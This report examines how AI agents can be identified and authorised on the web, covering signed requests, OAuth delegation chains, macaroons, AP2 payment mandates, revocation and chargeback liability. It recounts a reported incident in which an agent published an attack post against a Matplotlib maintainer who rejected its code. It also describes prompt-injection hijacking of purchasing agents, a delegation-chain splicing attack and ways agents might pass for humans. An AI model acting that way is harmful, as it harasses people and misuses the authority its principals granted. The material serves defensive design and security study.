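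A shop can't solve this by rejecting every unsigned request, since ordinary browsers don't sign theirs either. Meunier and Major write that a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person or a program, or is trying to hide. Operators may also have a reason not to sign. If shops use signatures to block agents, an agent that passes for a person will work better, and Perplexity had already refused to use a label that would have let Amazon block its assistant. Shops could encourage signing with benefits such as fewer challenges or faster access.

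Loosemore proposes putting limits on the action, whoever performs it. A service can cap spending, ask for fresh confirmation before anything unusual, send a receipt and let the customer undo the result. For instance, the supplier could telephone P before shipping a large order to a new address. These measures work even when nobody knows an agent is involved.

NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. An agent that controls the customer's browser might also click "allow" itself, so the request should go to another device or person.

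### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, closed the request, citing a rule that contributions must come from people. According to Willison (2026), the account responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh for rejecting the code. To write the post, the agent had searched Shambaugh's earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. At that stage the agent was still active on GitHub, and nobody had taken responsibility for it.

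People had little doubt that they were dealing with an agent. Willison inferred from the account's profile and behaviour that it ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that anybody can install. But Shambaugh couldn't find out who had started it. The AI Incident Database lists a later post of his titled "The Operator Came Forward", so he apparently learned of the operator because that person chose to speak up.

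Web Bot Auth would have done little to help Shambaugh. An operator who wants to stay hidden can publish a key on a new domain and abandon it later, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol isn't designed to prevent this. The protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognize them. An identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues propose would have given Shambaugh somebody to contact, but only if the operator had registered truthfully.

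GitHub was in a stronger position, because the agent needed an account there. A platform could require each agent's account to name a responsible person, and disclose that name only after a serious complaint. It would then hold a list of everyone who runs an agent on it and decide when to reveal a name.

### Whoever keeps the list

A more general objection to agent credentials is that they give power to whoever keeps the lists of recognized agents. A verified signature identifies an agent, but the site still has to decide which agents to let in. Few shops will judge thousands of operators themselves. Cloudflare recognizes registered bots through its Verified bots program, and Akamai sorts verified requests into its own directory, from which its customers choose what to allow, delay or block. A company that handles traffic for a large part of the web could shut out a small operator by leaving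 it off the list.

Supporters reply that Web Bot Auth needs no registry because anyone with a domain can publish a key. Meunier and Major also required that it work without an earlier relationship between the agent and the site. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a study of how websites treat agents, recommends signed requests for a similar reason, since they would let any operator prove what it is without owning a block of network addresses. Where registries do exist, there can be several. Meunier is also working on a registry format, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), in which registries link to operators' own directories instead of containing the keys, so operators keep control of them.

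*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes checking signatures against a registry that registered operators maintain, and compares this to DKIM, the signatures that mail servers add to email. But with DKIM, each domain publishes its own key, as in Web Bot Auth. Even so, people who run small mail servers often complain that large providers reject their messages when the signatures are valid. Open publication of keys prevents anybody from controlling who has a name, but large companies can still refuse to accept that name.

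### Identifiers that follow people around

Flanagan warns that services could link one person's activities. This matters more for agents, because their requests may reveal more than browsing does. Someone might ask an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A service that could link those instructions would learn what the person wanted and why.

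Meunier and Major forbid tying a signing key to a particular human, and advise against long-lived identifiers unless they are necessary. This protects customers of a large operator, since the operator's key reveals only that one of its thousands of customers sent the request. It protects people who run their own agents much less, because someone who publishes an agent's key on a personal domain reveals that domain to every site the agent visits.

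Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential show only part of it. In one common design, the issuer attaches a random number to each statement, hashes each pair, and signs the list of hashes. To show one statement, the holder reveals it and its random number, and the relying party checks that their hash is on the signed list. The random numbers prevent anyone from discovering the hidden statements by hashing likely guesses. O could show that it had passed a security audit without disclosing its customer list.

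But the signed list looks the same every time, so two shops that compare records can tell they have seen the same credential. The holder can avoid this by getting a separate copy for each shop, with new random numbers and a different key. The furniture supplier would then recognize a returning agent but couldn't use the credential to match it with a visitor to another shop. The shops could still make the match from details such as the delivery address.

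Anonymous credentials offer more privacy. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes an early design in which O registers with an "anchor", an organization that checks operators against a published policy. The policy might require O to be a real company or to have paid $100. On its first visit to a site, O's agent gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid endorsement from the anchor, and receives a credential good for a limited number of requests. The proof includes a number derived from the site's domain and the current period. The number stays the same at that site throughout the period, so the site can refuse to issue the same agent a second credential, but it is different at every site. The site learns only that one of the anchor's customers is visiting.

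A site that can't tell visitors apart can limit each one's requests, but it can't block a particular agent or audit its behaviour. An anchor with five customers gives them little anonymity, and an agent's network address may identify it anyway. The design also shifts gatekeeping to the anchors, because a site can't discriminate between customers of the same anchor but can refuse the anchor itself. Rescorla and Barnes expect that a large traffic-handling company might run its own anchor.

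According to an agenda from the IETF (2026), the working group gave signed requests and anonymous credentials with a request limit 40 minutes each in July. An anonymous credential would be enough while the agent compares desks, and a signed request would be better when it places the order.

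## Delegation chains from a person to an agent

A supplier can use a signature from O's domain to check whose key signed the order, but not whether P agreed to buy anything. P has to give the agent a record of the agent's authority that a supplier can check without knowing either company. OAuth provides such a record when a person gives one program access to one account. Agents are harder to handle because they pass parts of a task to other agents, and the supplier then has to judge every handover.

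### Borrowing the buyer's login

The simplest way for O's agent to order desks is to log in as Anna, P's buyer. She can give it her password, or let it work in a browser where she has already signed in. The supplier's records then show that Anna placed the order. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, calls this kind of arrangement impersonation. A system can limit how long the impersonation lasts and what it covers, but within those limits a service can't tell the agent from the person.

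With impersonation, if P disputes the order six weeks later, neither side can tell from the supplier's records whether Anna or the agent placed it. Anna can shut the agent out only by changing her own password. Until she does, it can do everything she can, including changing the delivery address.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, but warns that agents that operate a browser bypass the authorization controls that services place on other programs.

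Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the record names both the agent and the party it acts for.

### One token, field by field

Suppose P lets O's agent spend up to $5,000 on furniture at this supplier until the end of 2026. P's authorization server, the system that manages access to P's accounts, could sign a token with this content:

```
{
  "iss": "firm-P-login",
  "aud": "furniture-supplier",
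  "sub": "firm-P",
  "act": { "sub": "operator-O/purchasing-agent" },
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "purchase", "category": "furniture",
      "max_total": "5000", "currency": "USD" }
  ],
  "exp": 1798761600
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The server that signed the token |
| aud (audience) | The only service that should accept it |
| sub (subject) | The principal, firm P |
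| act (actor) | The agent now acting for P |
| scope | The kind of action the token permits |
| authorization_details | The limits on that action |
| exp (expiry) | The start of January 1, 2027, in seconds since 1970 |

Under impersonation, the token would have no actor field.

The scope field holds a list of words whose meaning each service defines for itself, so it is poorly suited to stating an amount of money. A 2023 extension to OAuth added the structured details. Sweeney (2026) points out in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* that the extension, though it supplies the format, has no vocabulary for agents and no rules for narrowing their authority. P and the supplier would have to agree in advance on what "purchase" and "max_total" mean, including whether the $5,000 covers tax and delivery.

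The supplier also has to track the total spent under each token. If the agent presents the same token with two orders of $4,800, each order is within the limit, but the supplier needs a record of the first to see that the second takes the total over the limit.

### Exchanging one token for another

P often won't know in advance which supplier the agent will choose. A token that works everywhere for weeks would also be dangerous if somebody stole it. Token exchange, the procedure that Jones and colleagues define, lets the agent hold a general grant and trade it for a narrow token whenever it needs one:

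1. P's authorization server gives O's agent a token that represents P and is usable only at that server. It can include a "may_act" field, which names the parties allowed to act for P.
2. The agent finds some desks and sends the server a request. The request contains P's token as the "subject token" and a token proving the agent's own identity as the "actor token". It also names the furniture supplier and the scope the agent wants.
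3. The server authenticates the sender, checks both tokens and applies P's rules.
4. The server issues a new token for that supplier, which might expire within minutes. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds.
5. The agent presents the new token with its order. The supplier checks the server's signature, the audience, the expiry and the limits.

If the agent leaves out the actor token, it can get only an impersonation token. Even if the agent includes the actor token, the server decides whether the new token will name both parties. Servers should authenticate whoever makes the request, because otherwise anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

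### What a token records about earlier agents

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a subagent to collect quotes from several suppliers. The subagent makes an exchange of its own and receives a token with these fields:

```
"sub": "firm-P",
"act": {
  "sub": "operator-O/quote-finder",
  "act": { "sub": "operator-O/purchasing-agent" }
},
"scope": "quotes.read"
```

The outermost actor is the one now making requests, and each nested actor is an earlier one. A supplier that reads the fields from the inside out can follow the task from the purchasing agent to the quote finder.

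However, the supplier isn't allowed to act on that history. Jones and colleagues require a service to base its decision on the top-level fields and the current actor alone, and state that earlier actors "are informational only". If the supplier had blocked the purchasing agent for past misconduct, it couldn't refuse the quote finder on that ground under the standard. The nested entries also contain only identities, not what each earlier agent was allowed to do or until when, so the supplier can't check that the subagent received less authority than its parent.

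The authorization server signs the finished token, but the standard doesn't require the agents to sign the individual handovers. Sweeney describes an attack that exploits this gap, delegation chain splicing, which was disclosed to the OAuth working group in February 2026. Suppose a compromised program has kept tokens from two unrelated jobs, one representing P and the other identifying a freight agent that works for Q. It sends the first to the server as the subject token and the second as the actor token. Both are genuine, so the server may issue a properly signed token in which the freight agent acts for P, although P never delegated anything to it. A server that checks the may_act field could refuse the request, but the standard leaves that field optional.

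### A grant that the principal signs

In token exchange, the supplier relies on the server's word that P delegated its authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the person who delegates should sign the grant as well. They build on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind many "sign in with" buttons, and use three credentials:

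- The user's ID token, which the login provider signs, identifies the person. It is the same token that people already use to sign in to websites.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's abilities and limits and its relation to other systems.
- The delegation token authorizes the agent to act. The person signs it, and it contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, along with the scope, the expiry and an address for checking whether the person has revoked it.

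Anna would log in, register O's agent with the login provider and sign the delegation token. The supplier would check all three credentials and confirm that the delegation token refers to the other two, so an attacker couldn't combine Anna's grant with a different agent's identity. The supplier would still have to trust the login provider to have identified Anna correctly, and Anna would need a signing key, which an ordinary login doesn't require.

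A credential that describes an agent's limits can prevent mistakes as well as fraud. South and colleagues imagine a physician whose agent logs in to a patient portal with the physician's basic credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process because it handles only text. Its diagnosis leaves out the video, and the physician overlooks the standard warning. If the credential had stated the limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

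A model may misread an instruction from Anna such as "get us 12 standing desks, under 5k, by the 14th", or follow a later instruction that contradicts it. South and colleagues therefore recommend expressing the limits as structured rules on resources, such as accounts, files and web addresses, which ordinary software can enforce even if somebody tricks the model. A model would translate Anna's instruction into these rules, and Anna would correct and approve them before the agent started. South and colleagues leave open how reliably models make this translation.

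### Giving a subagent less authority

The quote finder needs permission to read prices but not to place orders. Under the general rule, which engineers call scope attenuation, each handover may reduce the authority passed on but never increase it.

Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, define a subagent's authority as the intersection of three sets of permissions. Suppose P allows the purchasing agent to delegate reading catalogues and requesting quotes. The quote finder's own credential permits it to read catalogues, request quotes and book freight. The purchasing agent grants it permission only to read catalogues. Reading catalogues is the only action in all three sets, so the quote finder can't book freight for P, even though it has that permission in other work.

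Macaroons, a kind of credential that researchers at Google and two universities designed in 2014, enforce attenuation mathematically. They use an HMAC, a hash that also takes a secret key as input, so only somebody with the key can compute the result. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, use each result as the key for the next one. Suppose P has a trade account with the supplier, which keeps a secret root key K for that account:

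s₀ = HMAC(K, "trade account of firm P")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "furniture only, at most $5,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before January 1, 2027")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "read quotes only")

The supplier computes s₀ and gives it to P with the text it covers. P adds two restrictions and gives the purchasing agent the three lines of text and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The purchasing agent adds the last restriction and gives the quote finder the four lines of text and s₃. P and the purchasing agent can add their restrictions without contacting the supplier.

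To check a request, the supplier starts from K, recomputes the chain from the four lines and compares the result with s₃. The request must also satisfy every restriction. If the quote finder deletes "read quotes only", it needs s₂, the value that matches the shorter text, and it can't feasibly compute s₂ from s₃. Adding "at most $50,000" wouldn't help, because the $5,000 limit would still apply.

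A restriction can also require proof from another party. P could add a condition requiring its personnel system to confirm that Anna still works there. The agent would then have to get a fresh confirmation, which is also a small macaroon, and present it with the original.

Macaroons have two drawbacks for the supplier and P. The chain proves how far the authority extends but not which agents passed it on, because it doesn't record who added each restriction. Checking a macaroon also requires K, and anybody with K can create one. A freight company without K couldn't verify P's macaroon. The supplier could verify it but could also have forged it, so the macaroon would be weak evidence against P in a dispute.

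A chain of public-key signatures avoids both problems. P signs a statement that the purchasing agent's key may buy furniture up to $5,000. The agent signs a statement that the quote finder's key may read quotes, and the quote finder signs its request. Anyone who knows P's public key can verify the signatures in order and compare each grant with the one before it.

| Method | Who can check it | Can an agent narrow it without a server? | Does it show who passed it on? |
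|---|---|---|---|
| Nested actor fields | Anyone who trusts the authorization server | No | Yes, on the server's word |
| Macaroon | The service that issued it | Yes | No |
| Chain of signatures | Anyone with the principal's public key | Yes | Yes |

Signatures take more computation than HMACs. On a 2.33 GHz Intel server, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC, 458 for an RSA signature and 54,000 for generating an RSA key pair. These differences mattered for web services handling many small requests, but they matter much less for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond each time. Newer signature schemes also create keys far faster than RSA.

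None of these methods limits the total that several subagents spend. If the purchasing agent gives two subagents authority to spend $3,000 each, both grants are narrower than its own $5,000, but together they allow $6,000, so somebody has to keep a shared count. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks a session's history and budget and rejects actions that would break the rules in combination. Its guarantee holds only if it considers requests one at a time.

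In other systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, a model chooses the narrower scope by selecting the permissions that best match the task, and cryptography then prevents anyone further along the chain from widening it. If the model chooses too broad a scope, the cryptography enforces that scope anyway.

### No finished standard for longer chains

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues concluded that no production-ready standard traces authority through several agents to the person who gave it, in a form that every service along the way can verify. One reason they gave is that no widely deployed token format contains a verifiable chain. The other is that services have no shared vocabulary for scopes, so a program can't check whether one grant is narrower than another.

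In June, the IETF's OAuth group added agents that act for users to its charter. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, describes how to apply existing standards to agents. The IETF's WIMSE group had adopted the draft by September. As Sweeney notes, the draft identifies the need for delegation mechanics but does not define new ones.

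Other drafts propose those mechanics. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve the list of actors across exchanges. Some disclose the whole chain and others only part of it, which might help a firm keep a freight company from learning which agents and operators it uses. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new token field that holds a verifiable record of each handover.

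In Sweeney's proposal, a server checks each delegation from one agent to another. It confirms that the new authority is a strict subset of the old one, then signs a receipt naming both agents, both tokens and the permitted actions. Each new token refers to its receipts, so a checker can follow them back to the person's original consent. This would defeat the splicing attack, because no receipt would connect P's token to Q's freight agent. The server also keeps a record of each consent for at least 90 days, which is long enough for P's complaint after six weeks but too short for many commercial disputes.

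These are proposals, and Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts that each address part of the problem. Otsuka and colleagues' finding therefore still seems to hold, although the IETF has now put agents on its formal agenda.

The chain may also break at its last step, when the agent calls a tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside services. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an MCP tool call contains no verifiable reference to the consent that justified it. Diaconu and colleagues cite a 2026 measurement study that found that a large share of remote MCP servers don't authenticate callers.

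A complete chain may still not lead to one person. P's buyers might share an agent in a group chat, with Anna allowed to spend $5,000 and a colleague $500. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* reports that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If a token's subject is only "firm-P", the supplier can't tell whose limit applies.

### Chains that cross companies

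Suppose O's agent asks a freight company for a delivery price. The freight company's authorization server has no reason to accept a token signed by P's. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, define a method with two steps:

1. The agent exchanges its token at P's server for a signed grant that the freight company's server can read.
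2. The agent presents the grant to the freight company's server, which checks it and issues its own token.

The draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues is further along than the others. In August 2026 it was in the queue for publication as a proposed standard. Its method passes P's identity and authorization to the next company but, as Sweeney observes, doesn't restrict what each company along the chain may then do.

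The two servers must also have a reason to trust each other. Diaconu and colleagues consider it impractical for a company to arrange this with every partner. In their design, an agent identifies itself with a web address. The receiving server fetches a file from that address, which contains verifiable credentials describing the agent and its permissions, and applies its own rules. The freight company therefore doesn't need an agreement with P, but it still has to decide which credential issuers to trust. It must also work out what the permissions mean, because "orders.create" at the furniture supplier may have no equivalent at a freight company.

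### Taking authority back

Suppose P withdraws its approval at noon. P's authorization server can refuse new exchanges immediately, but a one-hour token that the agent collected at 11:50 will still pass the supplier's checks until 12:50, because the supplier verifies the signature and expiry without contacting P. Any subagents with their own tokens can also continue. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so whether a revocation carries over depends on the implementation.

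Short-lived tokens reduce the delay, but a purchase that takes days will outlast any of them. One 2026 draft would give agents long-lived credentials to renew their access while the user is offline. Sweeney would instead keep such credentials on the server and give agents only tokens that last 15 minutes by default and an hour at most.

The supplier can also check on each use whether the grant is still valid. A macaroon can include a condition that requires fresh confirmation from a revocation service. If the supplier stores the root keys in a database, it can also delete K, which cancels P's macaroon and every copy derived from it.

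In Sweeney's design, agents send their requests through the server, so it can stop them all. It must cancel a revoked token within one second and everything agents have derived from it within five. Sweeney recommends at most five handovers in a chain, partly to keep these cancellations manageable. But if the server fails, none of P's agents can work. Whoever runs it can also see everything they do.

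Cancelling every derived grant can remove access that a shared subagent should keep. Suppose P's purchasing and warehouse agents both use the same freight agent, and P dismisses the purchasing agent. VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, represents the grants as a graph and removes only the revoked connection, so the freight agent keeps its access as long as one independent path of authority remains.

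Revocation can also come too late for an action already under way. Zhou and Zhang point out that a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message waiting in a queue, and that a subagent may continue after its parent has changed the plan. A system therefore has to check authority again when the action takes effect. Once an order has shipped, the person who revoked approval has to rely on the seller's returns policy.

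### When a hijacked agent holds a valid credential

The main objection to delegation chains is that a valid chain proves only that P gave an agent some authority. An agent hijacked through prompt injection still holds the right key and an unexpired token. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority.

Narrow scope limits the damage a hijacker can do. If P's token permits only furniture, up to $5,000, delivered to P's own address, a hijacker can't send the desks to another address or use the token to empty P's bank account. But a dishonest seller could plant an instruction that makes the agent buy $4,800 worth of bad desks from that seller, and the order would satisfy every limit. P could restrict the agent to approved suppliers, but would then lose some of the benefit of having an agent shop around.

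Short token lifetimes help against thieves who copy a token, and requiring the agent to sign each request with its key helps more. Neither stops a hijacked agent, because it has the key and can request a new token every 15 minutes. Short lifetimes help against hijacking only once somebody notices it and tells the server to stop issuing tokens.

Another precaution is to keep the credentials away from the model. Sweeney's server stores P's passwords and access tokens, performs each permitted action itself and returns only the result. Bu (2026), in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, a message to an IETF mailing list, argues for similarly separating the part of the agent that plans in natural language from the part that uses credentials. The part that uses credentials can then enforce its own rules even if an attacker has compromised the planning part. An attacker who hijacks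 the agent then has no password to steal, but can still make it request anything that P has authorized.

The remaining option is to check the agent's actions. Among the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, Progent tests the arguments of each tool call against a policy and requires approval before the policy can expand. ToolFence also checks where sensitive arguments came from, so it could accept a delivery address from P's records and reject one from a web page. VIGIL checks the order of events and how values move from one call to the next. With SUDP, a person approves a standard description of one operation, and a separate custodian carries out only that operation.

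Such checks depend on correctly written rules and a monitor that sees every relevant action. They also protect P's address better than they protect the choice of seller. P's address should never come from a stranger's web page, but the name of a new furniture seller usually will, because the agent is searching for one. The supplier can compare an order with the token and with P's earlier purchases, but it can't see the pages the agent read, so it may have no sign that one of them contained the instruction to buy.

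## Signed approval of a single transaction

A grant to spend up to $5,000 on furniture covers any order within that limit, including one that P doesn't want. Payment companies have developed a narrower signed record of what a principal approved, called a mandate. In its strictest form, a mandate covers one finished order, with its items, price and seller. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most openly documented scheme. In April 2026 Google released a new version and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, according to PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

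### One order for 40 chairs

Suppose Anna, P's buyer, asks O's agent for 40 chairs, which the supplier sells at $80 each, or $3,200 in all. Besides the agent and the supplier, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives roles to the supplier's payment processor, to a credential provider (the company that holds P's card details) and to a "trusted surface", the screen on which Anna approves the purchase. A language model may not run that screen. With Anna present, the order goes through these steps, which AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out:

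1. The agent fills a cart. The supplier's server returns a signed order for 40 chairs at $80.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate contains the signed order and its hash. The payment mandate contains the same hash, the supplier's name, P's card and the amount, which AP2 writes in cents as 320000.
3. The approval screen shows Anna the contents. She confirms with a fingerprint or something similar, and the software signs both mandates.
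4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it, consults the card network if necessary, and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier. The supplier's software checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the order it signed.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same order and takes the payment.
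7. The supplier signs a checkout receipt with an order number, and the processor signs a payment receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

Because the two mandates share one hash, nobody can change the order after Anna approves it without failing a check.

| Attempted change | What fails |
|---|---|
| The agent edits the signed order from 40 chairs to 400 | The supplier's signature on the order, and the hash |
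| The agent gets a new order for 400 chairs and attaches Anna's approval | The hash, because Anna approved a different order |
| The agent raises the amount in the payment mandate to $32,000 | The signature on the payment mandate |
| The supplier raises the price to $90 and signs a new order | The hash, because neither mandate covers the new order |

The payment mandate doesn't list the goods, so the credential provider learns that P is paying this supplier $3,200 but not what for. AP2 also requires the supplier to sign with a method that adds fresh randomness, so nobody can identify the goods by hashing likely orders.

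The signature in step 3 can come from Anna's own key or from the agent's operator, O, which signs to confirm that she approved. If O signs, the supplier has to trust O. If P later claims that O's agent went beyond its instructions, a record signed by O is weaker evidence than one signed with a key that only Anna controls.

In a dispute, an investigator would collect the two mandates and two receipts, recompute the hashes and check which order each party handled. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these records. P's complaint arrives after six weeks, so the supplier should store its copies for at least several months.

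The signatures don't protect the steps before the agent drafts the mandates. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) list 48 threats to AP2, many of which involve manipulating the catalogues, tools or messages an agent relies on. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. If a hijacked agent picks overpriced chairs and Anna approves them, every check above will pass.

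### Limits signed in advance

Anna may not be available when the agent is ready to buy. PaymentsJournal gives the example of concert tickets that an agent buys the moment they go on sale. AP2 handles this with "open" mandates, in which a person signs limits before any order exists. Anna might sign these:

- The seller is this supplier or one other.
- The order is for 40 chairs, of either of two models.
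- The total is at most $3,500.
- The approval expires on Friday.

The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another program that copies them can't use them. When the agent has assembled an order, it signs the final mandates with its own key and presents them with Anna's open ones. The supplier's software checks the seller and the items, and the credential provider checks the amount. An order for 41 chairs would fail the first check. If the price had risen to $90, the total of $3,600 would fail the second. A supplier that can't confirm a limit can send the order back for Anna to approve directly.

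The item check in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* compares product identifiers, so Anna has to know which chairs are acceptable. If she leaves that limit out, the agent can shop more freely, but her approval becomes closer to a general grant. The agent also can't buy 20 chairs from each of two sellers, because AP2's designers haven't settled how to prevent duplicate orders when one approval covers several purchases.

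Anna could let the agent reuse a payment approval, for instance once a month up to a yearly budget, but someone would then have to keep a running total of what it spends. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for one payment in whole cents, but one of its examples gives that maximum as 100.50. One program could therefore read a limit of 3500 as $35 and another as $3,500, so P should test how its credential provider reads the number before relying on the limit.

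One benefit for P is that the agent shows each party only the limits it needs to check. The spending limit goes to the credential provider, so the supplier needn't learn that P would have paid $3,500. (Its payment processor might.)

### Approvals used twice

An attacker might present a genuine approval a second time, which is called replay. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) analysed replay in the first version of AP2, along with failures to tie an approval to its original context. Without that tie, Anna's approval of the chairs could authorize a different purchase.

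Simultaneous requests make replay harder to stop. If two copies of the same approval reach a server within a few milliseconds, the server may find both unused and start both payments before recording either. The server can prevent this by making each approval single-use, and by checking it and marking it as used in one indivisible step. In the current version, as Aviv and colleagues describe it, a final mandate can authorize only one purchase, and whoever checks it must reject a repeat.

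An open mandate is still a weak point. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, but a hijacked agent can ignore the rule. If it sends orders to both of Anna's approved sellers at once, neither seller sees the other order. The credential provider sees both payments and is probably the only party that can stop the second.

Single-use approvals also don't help when several valid approvals conflict. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with four payments to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipient and one alternative for each payment, but allows at most one switch in total. The payer then decides to switch the recipient of the 12-unit payment, but the payment system can't yet confirm that decision.

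A cap of 12 units on payments to alternative recipients would permit the right switch. But it would also let a hijacked agent pay 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to each of the other three alternatives, sending all 24 units to the wrong people. If the system instead allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the agent can misdirect at most 16 units. No rule written without knowledge of the payer's decision can lower that maximum, because the payments that misdirect 16 units would be correct if the payer had chosen to switch one of the small payments instead.

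The gains were smaller in more realistic tests. Limiting the number of switches reduced the worst-case loss by about 10% to 17% in simulated batches of 16 to 64 payments, and by 2.7% in another set of tests. Three of the four researchers work for FluxA, a payments company.

### Whether Anna may commit P

A valid mandate shows that Anna's key was used to approve the chairs, but not that P allows her to spend $3,200. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority Protocol, which checks for that permission before the payment. It starts from P's record of who may commit the firm, for what purpose, up to what amount, during what period and with whose additional approval. The record can include an agent, with its own limits.

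Suppose the record lets O's agent spend $7,000 a month on furniture, and it submits the $4,800 order for desks and the $3,200 order for chairs at almost the same moment. Either order alone is within the limit, but together they come to $8,000. The protocol handles the desks, which arrive first, as follows:

1. It looks up the agent's current authority and computes a hash of the exact payment, including the payer, payee, amount, currency and period of validity.
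2. It reserves $4,800 of the monthly limit, which leaves $2,200.
3. It issues a short-lived credential for that payment alone.
4. The payment system uses up the credential as it pays, and the protocol stores a permanent record of the outcome.

When the request to buy the chairs arrives, only $2,200 is available, so the protocol doesn't issue a credential. A person with separate authority could still approve the purchase, using a biometric check tied to that exact payment. The agent never holds P's card details or anything else that would let it pay on its own. This process addresses two failures that an ordinary mandate doesn't detect: an employee ordering after their authority has ended, and several small orders that together exceed the limit.

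Blackburn and the other authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells the system, and their paper describes its architecture. The check also depends on P's record being accurate. If P forgets to remove Anna when she changes jobs, the protocol will keep confirming her authority.

### What the other schemes prove, and who pays

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. At the time, buyers had to agree to each step of a purchase, and sellers received an encrypted payment token, according to Fortune (2025). Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed requests to help sellers recognize approved agents. Mastercard says its Agent Pay issues payment tokens that tie an agent to an individual user. Most of the comparison below comes from *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which sells help with disputed charges.

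| Scheme | Is the agent known to the network? | Evidence of the person's consent | Evidence of the order | Who bears a disputed charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | Not necessarily | Mandate signed by the person or the operator | Hash of the order the seller signed | No rule of its own |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The seller deals with the agent's platform | The platform's record of approval | Order data sent to the seller | The seller handles refunds and disputes |
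| Visa's scheme | Yes | Consent that Visa's rules require the operator to obtain | The agent's stated intent and payment details | Usually the card issuer for fraud, the seller for a wrong order |
| Mastercard's scheme | Yes | Record of what the buyer meant to buy | The same record | Usually the card issuer for fraud, the seller for a wrong order |

If P denies approving the chairs, the card issuer typically bears the loss on a payment made through Visa's or Mastercard's agent program. If the agent instead entered P's card number on the supplier's website, the supplier usually bears the loss, as with other online sales. If P admits the agent acted on its behalf but says the chairs are wrong, the supplier pays unless it can show that the order matched what P approved.

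Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 make the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does. Chargeflow points out that the rules set no special procedure for disputes, so it isn't clear how a card issuer would apply this. The rules also require an order confirmation to remain available for at least 120 days. American Express protects cardholders against mistakes by registered agents but hasn't said how it will treat sellers.

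The hardest cases involve an agent that misunderstood a genuine instruction. Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, told Global News that Visa's usual rules depend on whether the buyer intended the purchase and the seller processed it correctly, and that they might need to change if both did their part and something went wrong in between. Suresh, writing for the payment processor Worldpay in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, considers it largely undecided who bears the loss. Small sellers are in the worst position because, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), large ones can shift the risk to the agent's platform by contract.

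### Approving without reading

Signed approval depends on people reading what they approve. Visa expects customers to confirm most agent purchases themselves at first, but Forestell, quoted by Fortune (2026), asked people to "imagine you do that a thousand times". Anna's fingerprint shows that she was there when the screen displayed the order, but not that she noticed the quantity was 400 instead of 40.

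Few published studies seem to measure how often buyers catch a wrong order. Surveys usually measure other things. For example, Visa Acceptance Solutions reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, and that fewer than four in ten would give one their saved payment details. These results suggest caution about granting access, but they are weak evidence of how carefully people read repeated approval requests.

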